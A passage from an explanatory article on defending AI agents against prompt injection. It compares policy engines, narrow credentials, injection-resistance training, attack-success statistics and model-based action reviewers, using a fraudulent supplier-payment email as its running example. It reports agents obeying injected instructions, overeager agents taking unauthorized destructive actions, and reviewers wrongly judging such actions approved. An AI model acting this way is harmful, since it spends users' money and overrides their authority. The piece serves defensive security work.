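A payment can pass all of these checks even if the assistant has already paid the invoice. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) describes this problem in AgentDojo's banking tasks, where a list of approved payees stops an injected payment to a stranger but not an injection that pays a listed biller twice. Each payment would be acceptable by itself, so a rule that blocks the second has to take the first into account.

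Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a system called FORGE that keeps this kind of history. It stores every message, tool call and tool result as a point in a graph, and draws an arrow from each event to any later event that it may have influenced. People write the policy in Datalog, a language originally made for querying databases, in which each rule derives a new fact from known ones. The symbol `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". Two rules for the bookkeeping assistant might look like this:

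```
Deny(a) :- Payment(a), Invoice(a, n),
           Completed(b), Payment(b), Invoice(b, n).

Deny(a) :- Payment(a), NewSupplier(a),
           not HasApproval(a).
```

The first rule denies a payment if the assistant has already completed one for the same invoice number. The second denies a payment to a new supplier unless somebody has approved it. When the assistant proposes a payment, FORGE pauses the call, collects the facts about the call, the agent's identity and the events that led to the call, and works out everything the rules imply. If the rules imply a denial, FORGE blocks the call, even if another rule would allow it. If they imply neither a denial nor a permission, the operator's chosen default applies.

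Datalog rules can refer to themselves, which makes them well suited to tracking provenance. Palumbo and colleagues define an event as tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, so the label carries through a chain of dependent events of any length. In their main example, an agent reads a vendor's document containing an injected instruction, reads a sensitive internal file, and then tries to email someone outside the company. Their rule blocks the email because it is going outside the company and its history includes both a tainted event and a sensitive one.

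A rule that blocked every tainted action would have the same problem as Biba's rules. In FORGE, each message the model writes depends on everything in the conversation so far, so once the assistant has opened an email in the ordinary loop, all its later payments are tainted. The rule in the vendor example stays usable because it also requires the other two conditions.

FORGE attaches to an existing agent by wrapping the code that calls the agent's model and tools, without changing the agent's reasoning. In a customer-service test, it usually reached a decision in less than a millisecond. Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that an action the policy denies will never run, provided that FORGE intercepts every relevant action and receives accurate facts. Inaccurate facts can defeat the duplicate-invoice rule, for example. If the assistant copies the invoice number from an email, an attacker can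 resend the same bill with a new number. A rule that compared payments with the firm's own purchase orders would be harder to get around.

CaMeL's policies cannot easily express requirements about a whole run, because each policy works with the information available at a single call. CaMeLoT, the extension that Nikolaou and colleagues propose, translates CaMeL's plan into a diagram of the possible steps and checks every path through it before the run begins. It can therefore reject a plan that would make a payment before seeking approval, which saves the cost of running it. It can also require that an action eventually happens, such as closing every security ticket the agent opens. A system that only blocks calls cannot enforce this. If a plan fails the check, the planning model receives the path that broke the rule and tries again.

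A plan written in ordinary Python is difficult to analyse before it runs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects that features such as exceptions and loosely typed values prevent strong guarantees about where data will flow. Nikolaou and colleagues avoid much of this problem because CaMeL accepts only a small part of Python, without open-ended loops. Their diagram includes some paths that could never occur, so CaMeLoT may reject a safe plan.

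### Credentials that limit what the agent can reach

All of these systems assume that the agent can act only through the check. If the assistant can also run code on a machine that holds the bank password, it can bypass the check. A narrower credential lets the receiving service refuse the action itself. For example, the owner could give the assistant a credential that lasts ten minutes and works only for payments to registered accounts, if the bank offers one. The bank would then refuse the attacker's payment however it arrived.

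Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* sets out a reference architecture along these lines for Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. A person first defines a template for a type of task. When a task of that type starts, software takes the permissions common to the template, the person who asked and the agent's service, then applies the data owner's rules. The resulting permissions are the most the task can ever have. The agent receives a credential for those permissions, which expires no later than the task does.

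The application that runs the agent holds a secret key that it must use with the credential, and it never gives the model the key. A thief who steals only the credential cannot use it. An existing internet standard ties a credential to a key in this way, but its proof covers only a request's address and type, not the body, which would contain a payment's account number and amount. The application therefore has to lock each request against changes, check it and send exactly what it checked.

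Permissions can also shrink during the task, through a mechanism Silverlock calls the Trust Ratchet. In his example, a finance agent compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers every night. It may open support cases with the processor, because exceptions sometimes need one. The report is protected data, so the application holds it back when it arrives. The application then removes the agent's permission to contact the processor, waits for every enforcement point to confirm the change, and only then shows the agent the report. Later, the agent reads a ledger entry containing an instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. When the agent tries to do so, the application rejects the attempt, and the network separately blocks a direct connection.

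Like Biba's rule on reading, the ratchet takes permissions away from the agent when it reads something. But Silverlock designed it mainly to prevent leaks, and sensitive data triggers it. To stop the false payment, the firm would have to remove the agent's permission to make payments once it reads an email, which would again leave the suppliers unpaid.

Narrowing matters more when one agent hands work to another. Suppose the bookkeeping assistant passes the mailbox search to a sub-agent. If the sub-agent receives a copy of the assistant's credential, instructions injected through an email can cause it to make a payment. A safer design exchanges the credential for one that only allows reading the invoices folder. The internet standard OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange supports such exchanges and can record the chain of agents that a request passed through. It doesn't guarantee a narrower credential,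 because that depends on the issuing server's policy. In Silverlock's model, the task's ceiling covers all the work in the same run, so broader authority requires a new task. Even a sub-agent that can only read may report the wrong account number, so the assistant's payment still needs its own check.

Silverlock says nobody can comfortably claim to have solved the problem of an agent that serves several people at once. If Alice may see revenue figures and Bob may not, an agent that has summarized the figures for Alice can leak them when it answers Bob. Limiting the agent to what both may see would prevent that but make the agent less useful to Alice.

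### How the mechanisms compare

| Mechanism | What a rule can use | Who writes the rule | What it can miss | Fit with an existing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Tool name and arguments | An organization, developer or user for standing rules; normally a language model for each task | Harm through permitted calls; false statements to the user | Easy: a library or proxy |
| Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement | Agent's identity, request, outside facts and full response | The data's owner, then the agent's builder within that limit | Fields missing from a connector; inferences from permitted results | Easy once each tool has a connector |
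| CaMeL | One call, with the sources and permitted readers of its values | A developer, in Python | False values that the policy accepts; requirements over a whole run | Hard: a planned program replaces the usual loop |
| FIDES | Trust and confidentiality labels on the model's context and each argument | A developer, who also labels the data | Mislabelled data; information revealed by the order of calls | Moderate: keeps the loop but replaces the planner |
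| FORGE | The call, identity and earlier events | A user or organization, in Datalog | Events it did not record; false facts | Easy for frameworks it supports |
| Narrow credentials | The credential and the request that reaches the service | Whoever defines the task, and the service's operator | Misuse within the credential's limits | Little change to the agent, but the services must support narrow permissions |

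A firm can combine several of these controls. The bank would still refuse the payment if the firm's own software had a bug, and a history rule could catch the second payment that a narrow credential allows. But combining controls does not help if they all rely on the same incorrect data. If the attacker's account gets into the supplier register, the five-line policy, Progent and the bank would all approve the payment.

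### What companies offer in 2026

Mostly the simpler parts of this approach have reached products and official guidance. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has published a design for its agent platform, Bedrock AgentCore, in which the agent passes along its user's authorization. According to Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated*, the platform checks the user's token before the request reaches the agent. The database and outside services such as Salesforce then return only the records that the user may see. AWS calls the agent "an orchestrator, not a gatekeeper". The protection is weaker for document collections, which the design filters by department within the application. AWS recommends separate collections for customers who need stricter isolation.

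This protects one employee's data from another employee's agent. A salesperson cannot use the agent to read the finance department's invoices, whatever prompt they write. It does much less for the bookkeeping assistant, which works for the owner. The owner may pay any account, so a credential with the owner's full permissions lets the attacker's payment through. The firm would still need a rule about the particular payment.

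Guidance from AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organization, recommends this kind of check. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports that Gee Rittenhouse of AWS, Eric Johnson of SANS and three AWS specialists consider default deny at the tool call the most critical pattern for securing agents. They name two existing tools for running it at scale, Cedar and Open Policy Agent. Both evaluate rules that people write separately from the application, and neither is specific to AI. The prototype from Millstone and colleagues uses Cedar for basic permit-or-forbid decisions and adds its own instructions for deferring calls and trimming responses. A policy engine only evaluates the rules it receives, so the firm still has to provide the supplier register and the limit.

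Cloudflare's Agent Access Model is a design that others could build. Silverlock says that standards already cover much of the identity and delegation for an agent that serves one person. His architecture also requires the Trust Ratchet and the coordination it needs between the application and the network, which are not part of any standard. He suggests that organizations start with one agent, replace its standing key with a short-lived credential, and send all its tool calls and network traffic through enforcement points.

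Provenance tracking seems further from everyday use. Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES are research systems, and both require developers to label data and change how the agent plans. In February 2026, Kolluri and colleagues wrote that mainstream agents, including OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's computer-use agent and GitHub Copilot, rely on a person to confirm consequential actions. Copilot's chat assistant in Visual Studio Code, for instance, could make read-only calls by itself but had to ask the user about the others. Kolluri and colleagues want to use provenance to limit those questions to cases where the agent cannot establish that an action complies with the policy.

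## The case for relying on the agent's own judgement

Suppose Harlow Paper really has changed banks. Its email gives a new account number, but the register still holds the old one, so the five-line payment policy, which only compares the two numbers, refuses the payment. A good bookkeeper would look into it, and so could the assistant. It can read two years of correspondence with the supplier, find the letter that announced the move, and match the invoice to an order the owner placed last week.

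The best argument for letting the agent decide is that only the agent has the owner's request, the documents and the steps so far in one place. An outside check usually works from an extract. More information should never make a careful judge worse, because the judge can ignore whatever is irrelevant. But some of the agent's extra information comes from the attacker, and a language model can't always ignore it, so the strength of the argument depends on how well the model has been trained to do so.

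Outside checks usually take little computing time, but somebody has to write the rules, keep the supplier register current and answer requests for approval. The stricter designs, such as Biba's rules and CaMeL, also block useful work. If injections succeeded only once in a million attempts, few firms would accept the extra work and restrictions.

### How far developers rely on it

The large developers present the model's own judgement as one safeguard among several, and OpenAI gives it the most weight. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers OpenAI's most capable broadly released model, calls alignment "the primary lever to prevent potential misaligned behavior from our models" and monitoring an additional layer. The statement is about misbehaviour in general, but OpenAI's alignment training includes lessons in recognizing injection attempts. The stated aim is judgement that carries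 over to new situations.

OpenAI also leaves part of the authorization decision to the agent. It gives deployed agents a confirmation policy, which consists of instructions for when to stop and get the user's approval, for example before a purchase. The user can approve or reject an action only if the model stops for approval.

OpenAI tested this in realistic email, messaging and sales applications, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. The confirmation policy reduced unauthorized transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% of the relevant tests for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. It barely changed how often Astra leaked data (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it). Better training (6.8%) therefore achieved roughly what written instructions had achieved for the older model (7.4%), which supports relying on the agent's judgement. OpenAI made the tasks deliberately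 hard, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower. However, handling ambiguous instructions is a different problem from resisting an attacker who writes text to convince the model that the user has already approved.

Anthropic describes its defences as layers. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who attributes a success rate of "~0" for injections to the combination of the model's alignment, probes that look for injections, and Auto Mode, a setting in the company's coding agent. With Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic also added a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they run, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). This classifier is separate from the agent, so Anthropic doesn't rely on the agent's judgement alone, even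 where its results are best.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both been cautious about claiming success. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes an earlier 1% attack success rate against Anthropic's browser agent as "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem". OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a version of the case that fits these statements, trained judgement should stop most attacks, and outside controls should cover the actions where a rare failure would do serious harm.

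### How developers train models to resist injection

In 2024, researchers at OpenAI proposed an instruction hierarchy that ranks the operator's standing instructions above the user's request, and the user's request above anything a tool returns. Developers write training examples in which a lower-ranked text conflicts with a higher-ranked one, and reward the model for following the higher-ranked text. The bookkeeping assistant's model would learn to treat "pay into this account instead" in an email as part of the email's content, not as an instruction, because it didn't come from the owner.

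SecAlign, a method that Sizhe Chen and colleagues published the same year, teaches by contrast. Each training input x contains a legitimate instruction and an injected one. The developer supplies a good answer, which responds to the legitimate instruction, and a bad answer, which obeys the injection. Training then increases this difference, measured against the model as it was before:

log p(good answer | x) − log p(bad answer | x)

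The model learns to prefer the good answer and avoid the bad one, which would not appear in an ordinary training set of good answers.

A fixed set of attacks soon becomes too easy, so developers also use adversarial training. One model writes injections, the agent attempts its task with the injections present, and the developer trains the agent on the cases where it failed. As the agent improves, the attacking model has to find new attacks. OpenAI used an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to train Astra. The company also trained Astra to keep completing legitimate tasks, which matters because an agent could otherwise resist every injection by ignoring all emails.

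All three methods change how likely the model is to follow an injected instruction. The instruction is still in the same sequence of tokens as the owner's request, so the attacker can keep looking for wording that the training did not cover.

### What the newest models achieve

On OpenAI's internal tests of indirect injection, the share of attacks that models resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, so the share that succeeded fell to about one-eighteenth of its earlier level. The tests use GPT-Red, which OpenAI also used in training, so attackers with different methods may succeed more often.

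OpenAI therefore also reports an outside test by Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions in attacking AI systems. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks chosen from its 2026 competitions, covering coding, computer use and other tools. With safeguards on, attackers succeeded against Astra within 15 attempts in 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had the 0.21% chance of success found in the internal tests, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed only about 3% of the time.

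Another of OpenAI's tests used a simulated message board full of instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra both almost always found the board. Sol engaged with it 84% of the time and followed such instructions 52% of the time, while Astra engaged with it 27% of the time and followed none of the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% doesn't show how often Sol would follow such instructions in ordinary use, but the difference between the models is large.

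Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did at least as well as Claude Opus 5 on every injection test. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. The figures for Opus 5, released in July, are therefore a reasonable but imperfect guide to Opus 5.5. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes success rates for Gray Swan's attacks on Opus 5 of 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% within 15.

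The table also includes a browsing result for Opus 5 from The Decoder and results for older Claude models from VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* and an earlier VentureBeat article. "Safeguards" means protections the developer adds around the model.

| Model | Task | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
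| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use through a graphical screen | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use through a graphical screen | 200 | Off / on | 78.6% / 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browsing | Rate per attempt | Off / on | 31.5% / 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browsing | 129 scenarios | Not stated | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's attacks | 1 / 15 | Not stated | 0.2% / 2.0% |
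| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's attacks | 15 | On | 8.5% |

The 0.5% figure for Opus 4.8 describes Anthropic's whole system, because safeguards stopped about 98% of the browser attacks that the model's own judgement let through. The share of attempts that succeeded with safeguards off is better evidence for the model's judgement. According to VentureBeat, that share fell from 50.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8, and it was only 5.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, which was not yet on sale. That is clear progress, although nearly a third of attempts on Opus 4.8 still succeeded.

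A model's resistance also depends heavily on the task. Opus 4.6 withstood every attack in a constrained coding environment but failed most of the time on a graphical screen once attackers had 200 attempts. Anthropic's cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, has the same weakness. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that it largely matched the company's best models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. It did worse than those models on Gray Swan's benchmark, and most of its remaining weakness was in graphical computer use. A firm therefore can't assume that a developer's result for coding applies to an assistant that clicks through a banking website.

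Results from different system cards are hard to compare. Anthropic reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, while OpenAI reports 27.0%, although both used Gray Swan's attacks. They may have used different selections of those attacks or tested different versions of the model. So the gap between Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% isn't a precise measure of how much their safety differs.

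Late in 2026, Gray Swan published its own comparison, which it says it funds independently. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the rate at which attacks succeeded within 15 attempts was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights are public. Anthropic's models were close behind Google's. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A firm that runs a model with public weights on its own machines, perhaps to keep its accounts private, can't rely on judgement that only the best closed models have shown.

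*Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) reports an experiment with 950 agent runs on five leading models. Wang used a marked string to follow each injection from the moment an agent read it to the moment an agent acted on it. Every model read the injected text, and the differences in safety came entirely from what happened afterwards, so better models are safer because they handle the attacker's text better once they have read it.

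### One attempt and a hundred

Someone who can email the assistant once can email it again. If an attack succeeds with probability p and every attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Claude Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's leading model in late 2025. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on it in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. Anthropic lists this benchmark under tool use, separately from its coding tests. With p = 0.047, the formula predicts about 38% for ten attempts, which is close to the measured rate, and 99% for a hundred, which is far too high.

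The likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, and repeated attempts on a hard one keep failing. Suppose, hypothetically, that attacks on 63% of the scenarios each have a 7.5% chance of success and that attacks on the other 37% always fail. Then the success rates would be:

- 1 attempt: 0.63 × 7.5% ≈ 4.7%
- 10 attempts: 0.63 × (1 − 0.925^10) ≈ 34%
- 100 attempts: 0.63 × (1 − 0.925^100) ≈ 63%

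This simple mixture fits all three measurements. It shows how a modest average can hide a large group of scenarios in which a patient attacker will almost certainly win. If paying invoices belongs to that group, the owner learns very little from the 4.7%. The fit doesn't prove that any scenario is immune, because one with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a successful attack would look the same after a hundred attempts.

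Newer models do much better on this benchmark. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary, reports an attack success rate of 0.1% for one attempt against Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and still near zero for a hundred. For Opus 5 on Gray Swan's newer set of attacks, the formula predicts a success rate of about 3% within 15 attempts, and the measured rate was 2.0%.

Low success rates still add up for an attacker with many targets. Someone who sends one email to each of 10,000 firms can expect 20 payments at a success rate of 0.2%. If all the firms use the same model, the average is still 20, but a single email may fool thousands of assistants or none, because they are likely to respond alike in a way that 10,000 different human bookkeepers would not.

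### Attackers who adapt

An attack success rate covers only the attacks that testers tried. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences against injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules). They designed their attacks around each defence and kept improving the ones that failed. More than 90% of attacks succeeded against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero. The twelve defences included prompting techniques, filters and a version of SecAlign.

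This is strong evidence against trusting a low attack success rate that a developer measured with a fixed list of attacks. It is weaker evidence about today's leading models, because the defences came mostly from research papers and newer models have had more adversarial training. Anthropic and OpenAI also now report some tests with attackers that adapt. But 15 attempts from an existing collection are a much weaker test than a team that can keep revising its attack.

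*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues) reports on a public competition that covered tool calling, coding and computer use. To win, a participant had to make the agent do something harmful and keep the user from noticing. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once (Dziemian 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). The concealment matters for this argument because a user who receives a normal-looking report from the agent has no reason to check its judgement.

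Attackers are also improving. When Gray Swan launched its comparison of models, its chief scientist, Zico Kolter, warned that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. PromptArmor, a company that researches attacks on AI products, claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider in *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. It also claims that no other known benchmark has recorded a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon, but Gray Swan measured a 2.5% attack success rate for that model. Still, long tasks with many documents are a sensible place to look for failures that short tests miss.

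### Two claims that complete protection is impossible

If resisting every injection were mathematically impossible, better training could never guarantee it. Two papers from 2026 offer similar proofs, but they cover different things.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider a model that reads trusted instructions s followed by untrusted text u. They define a property called Semantic-Faithful Control. Take two untrusted texts, u and u′, that have the same meaning but a different form, such as an email with and without a string of nonsense at the end. The model's control decisions, which include whether to authorize a tool, must have exactly the same probabilities in both cases:

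if u and u′ mean the same, then control(s, u) = control(s, u′)

The argument that no such model can guarantee this has three steps.

1. The model turns every token into a list of numbers, called a vector, using one table for all sources. The word "pay" starts as the same vector in the owner's request and in the attacker's email. Anyone who tries to tell trusted from untrusted vectors has an error rate of at least ½(1 − TV), if both kinds are equally common. TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two groups of vectors are distributed identically to 1 when they don't overlap. At a TV of 0.98 the best possible error rate is 1%.
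2. Attention, the operation that combines information from different places in the text, mixes untrusted vectors into the calculation of control decisions.
3. Training uses a finite number of examples, but an attacker can express one meaning in infinitely many forms. Training therefore can't certify that the model treats all of them alike.

The overlap in the first step is obvious for the vectors that come straight from the table. For the vectors the model computes later, which take the surrounding text into account, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap and argue that it is realistic. This part of the proof would not apply to a model that perfectly separated the two sources internally.

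Violating the property is also different from losing money to an attacker. A model violates it even if a change of wording only moves the chance of a payment from 0.001% to 0.002%. But an assistant that paid the attacker's account however the email was worded would satisfy it, because the property lets decisions depend on what untrusted text means. Pant and colleagues call the property a minimal requirement, which seems fair, but their theorem does not establish how often attacks succeed.

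The theorem doesn't cover designs whose structure keeps trusted and untrusted text apart, or policy engines outside the model that decide whether a tool may run. An owner who needs a guarantee about authorization therefore has a reason to move the decision outside the agent. The theorem doesn't show that the outside policy would make good decisions.

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study wrappers, which are programs that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. They prove that no wrapper can have all three of these properties:

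- **Continuity:** similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- **Utility preservation:** safe prompts pass through unchanged.
- **Completeness:** every prompt is safe after the rewrite.

In a one-dimensional version of the argument, prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1 according to how dangerous they are, and those below 0.5 count as safe. The wrapper must leave safe prompts unchanged, including those at 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999. Because it is continuous, it must also leave the prompt at 0.5 unchanged. That prompt doesn't count as safe, so the wrapper isn't complete.

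This failure is at the very edge of safety, where it might do little harm. To prove that a whole region of prompts stays clearly unsafe, Bhatt and colleagues must also assume that danger rises faster near the edge than the wrapper can reduce it. They report this in two of the three models they tested. They also assume that prompts form a connected space without gaps, although real text is made of separate tokens. Their version for finite sets of prompts doesn't need that assumption, but it shows only that a complete defence must sometimes turn two different prompts into the same one, which a filter that replaces attacks with harmless prompts is designed to do.

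Bhatt and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics. This makes a logical error unlikely but doesn't establish that the assumptions describe real systems. They say their results don't rule out better training, changes to the model's architecture, hard blocklists, output filters or human review. The trilemma is therefore an argument against relying on products that clean up prompts. It has little bearing on an agent's trained judgement or on the fixed rules that could replace it.

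### Injections outside the laboratory

Laboratory rates apply only when an attack occurs. Estimating a firm's risk also requires knowing how often its agent will encounter injections and how good those injections will be.

In 2026, Google's security researchers searched an archive of public web pages for text aimed at AI systems. Much of what they found was harmless, including pranks, attempts to promote a website and requests that AI agents stay away. The malicious examples were mostly crude, though they were becoming more common. Their crudeness supports relying on the agent's judgement, since a model that resists most expert attacks should resist most crude ones. But an attacker who wants one firm's money would email that firm, and a search of public pages would not find the email.

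A single successful attack can also do a lot of damage, as happened in February 2026 with Cline, an open-source coding assistant. Its maintainers used an AI agent to sort problem reports, which anyone on the internet could file. The agent could run commands on the machine where it worked. The security researcher Adnan Khan disclosed that an attacker could take control of the agent through text in a report's title and open a path to the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline.

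About a week later, somebody used a stolen publishing credential to release a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' computers. People downloaded it roughly 4,000 times before the maintainers withdrew it some eight hours later. OpenClaw is not itself malicious, so the damage was small compared with what an attacker could have done with the same access.

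Only the agent's judgement kept a stranger's problem report from becoming a command on that machine. To sort reports, the agent needed permission only to read and label them, so the maintainers could have withheld its other permissions without making it less useful.

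## The case for a second model or a person as the judge

The judge outside the agent can be a second model or a person instead of a fixed rule. If an invoice gives a new bank account for the supplier Harlow Paper, a second model can compare the payment with what the owner asked for, and a person can phone Harlow Paper on a number the firm already has.

Coding agents raise many permission decisions that a rule can't make from the tool call alone. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a command that clears out old build files and recompiles a program. Depending on a file in the project, it may delete only files that the computer can regenerate, or it may delete the source code and its whole history. A rule based only on the command has to treat both cases alike, but a judge who looks at the project and knows what the user wanted can tell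 them apart.

### How the deployed reviewers work

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user before most commands. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, in which a model answers instead, the default on most plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is now the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains what happens to a proposed action:

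1. Fixed rules let through actions with little potential for harm, such as reading files and editing files inside the project.
2. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, which is a separate call to a language model. It first gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking.
3. If the first answer is to block, the model considers the same input again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
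4. A blocked action goes back to the agent with a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user takes over.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't argue that the user "implicitly approved" something. It also removes tool results, where injected text would appear. A separate filter scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attack.

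OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks network access by default. When Codex requests an action outside the sandbox, a second Codex agent decides whether to allow it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this reviewer typically receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their outputs. It can also look up missing facts, but it doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning. OpenAI's reviewer therefore reads untrusted content that Anthropic withholds from its classifier.

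Google Chrome's design is closer to Anthropic's. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes the User Alignment Critic, a separate model that checks whether each action serves the user's goal and vetoes those that don't. The critic receives only a description of the action, not unfiltered web content.

*Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes a system that Google has also proposed, for whole companies. Fixed policies set a baseline, and a reasoning engine above them can allow an action, deny it or require more evidence. To keep decisions fast, AI works out most of the relevant facts beforehand, including each employee's current assignments and how sensitive each document is. In one example, an AI sales agent with valid credentials tries to open a confidential strategy document. The employee who prompted it works only on financial services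 accounts in one region. The system asks the employee to confirm the request, then asks the team that owns the document to approve it.

### How often reviewers are wrong

A reviewer can err by letting a harmful action through or by blocking an acceptable one. Anthropic published both error rates for auto mode at its launch. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's. The August row comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Google's two papers give no error rates.

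| Reviewer | Test | Harmful actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode at launch | 52 real cases of an overeager agent | 17% | |
| Auto mode at launch | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | |
| Auto mode at launch | 10,000 ordinary tool calls | | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | 1,053 planted dangerous commands | 11% | |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% | |
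| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic injections, three categories | 0.7% | |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic injections, all categories | 9.8% | |
| Codex Auto-review | Real requests that users had approved | | 0.9% |

The 17% is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 30%. It also reflects a choice to miss more overeager actions in order to wrongly block fewer ordinary calls. The classifier's quick first answer missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. The second look cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but let more overeager actions through. OpenAI's 9.8% may overstate the danger, since Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the cases the reviewer allowed weren't serious and that researchers often agreed with its decisions.

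In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier took that as permission to overwrite the shared history. The classifier therefore failed most often at deciding what a user meant to authorize, which is the main reason to have a judge instead of a rule.

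*Measuring the Permission Gate* independently tested auto mode on tasks that were deliberately unclear about how far the user's permission went. It found a much higher miss rate, partly because edits inside the project never reach the classifier. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the rate as 81% over 128 scenarios. Ordinary requests are usually clearer, so 81% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in daily use, but it does suggest that vague instructions are a serious problem for this kind of reviewer.

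### A model judging a model

Willison objects that reviewers like these can fall for the same trick as the agent. In June 2026 he praised ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which limits outgoing network requests, because its fixed rules don't depend on "AI systems that themselves can be subverted by sufficiently devious attacks" (Willison, 2026). A year earlier, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, he had called a 95% detection rate "very much a failing grade" for security, where attackers keep trying until they find the other 5% (Willison, 2025). OpenAI's experience partly supports this objection, since its testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such a system ever to give firm guarantees.

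An attacker can't easily persuade a judge that never reads the attacker's text. Suppose a file tells a coding agent to send the project's secret keys to an outside address. Anthropic's classifier never reads the file, but it can detect that the user didn't ask to send the keys anywhere. The attacker has to make the agent propose an action that looks right by itself. In the earlier illustration, 20% of attempts manipulate the agent. If the judge then missed 5.7% of harmful actions, about 11 attempts in 1,000 would succeed (0.20 × 0.057), compared with 180 if the agent checked itself. But the 5.7% comes from synthetic leaks, and an attacker who studied the judge would probably do better.

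The isolation is also incomplete, because the attacker can influence the tool call. The false payment, for example, contains the attacker's account number. A longer argument, such as an email body or a script, could carry the attacker's sentences to the reviewer.

Anthropic commissioned a test of whole systems from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models with auto mode on, but only 0.09% succeeded with it off, so the result is very weak evidence of how well the reviewer works. The test is more informative about Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with no restrictions and 5.83% with Auto-review. Some of that improvement may come from the sandbox, and OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.

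### What the isolated judge doesn't know

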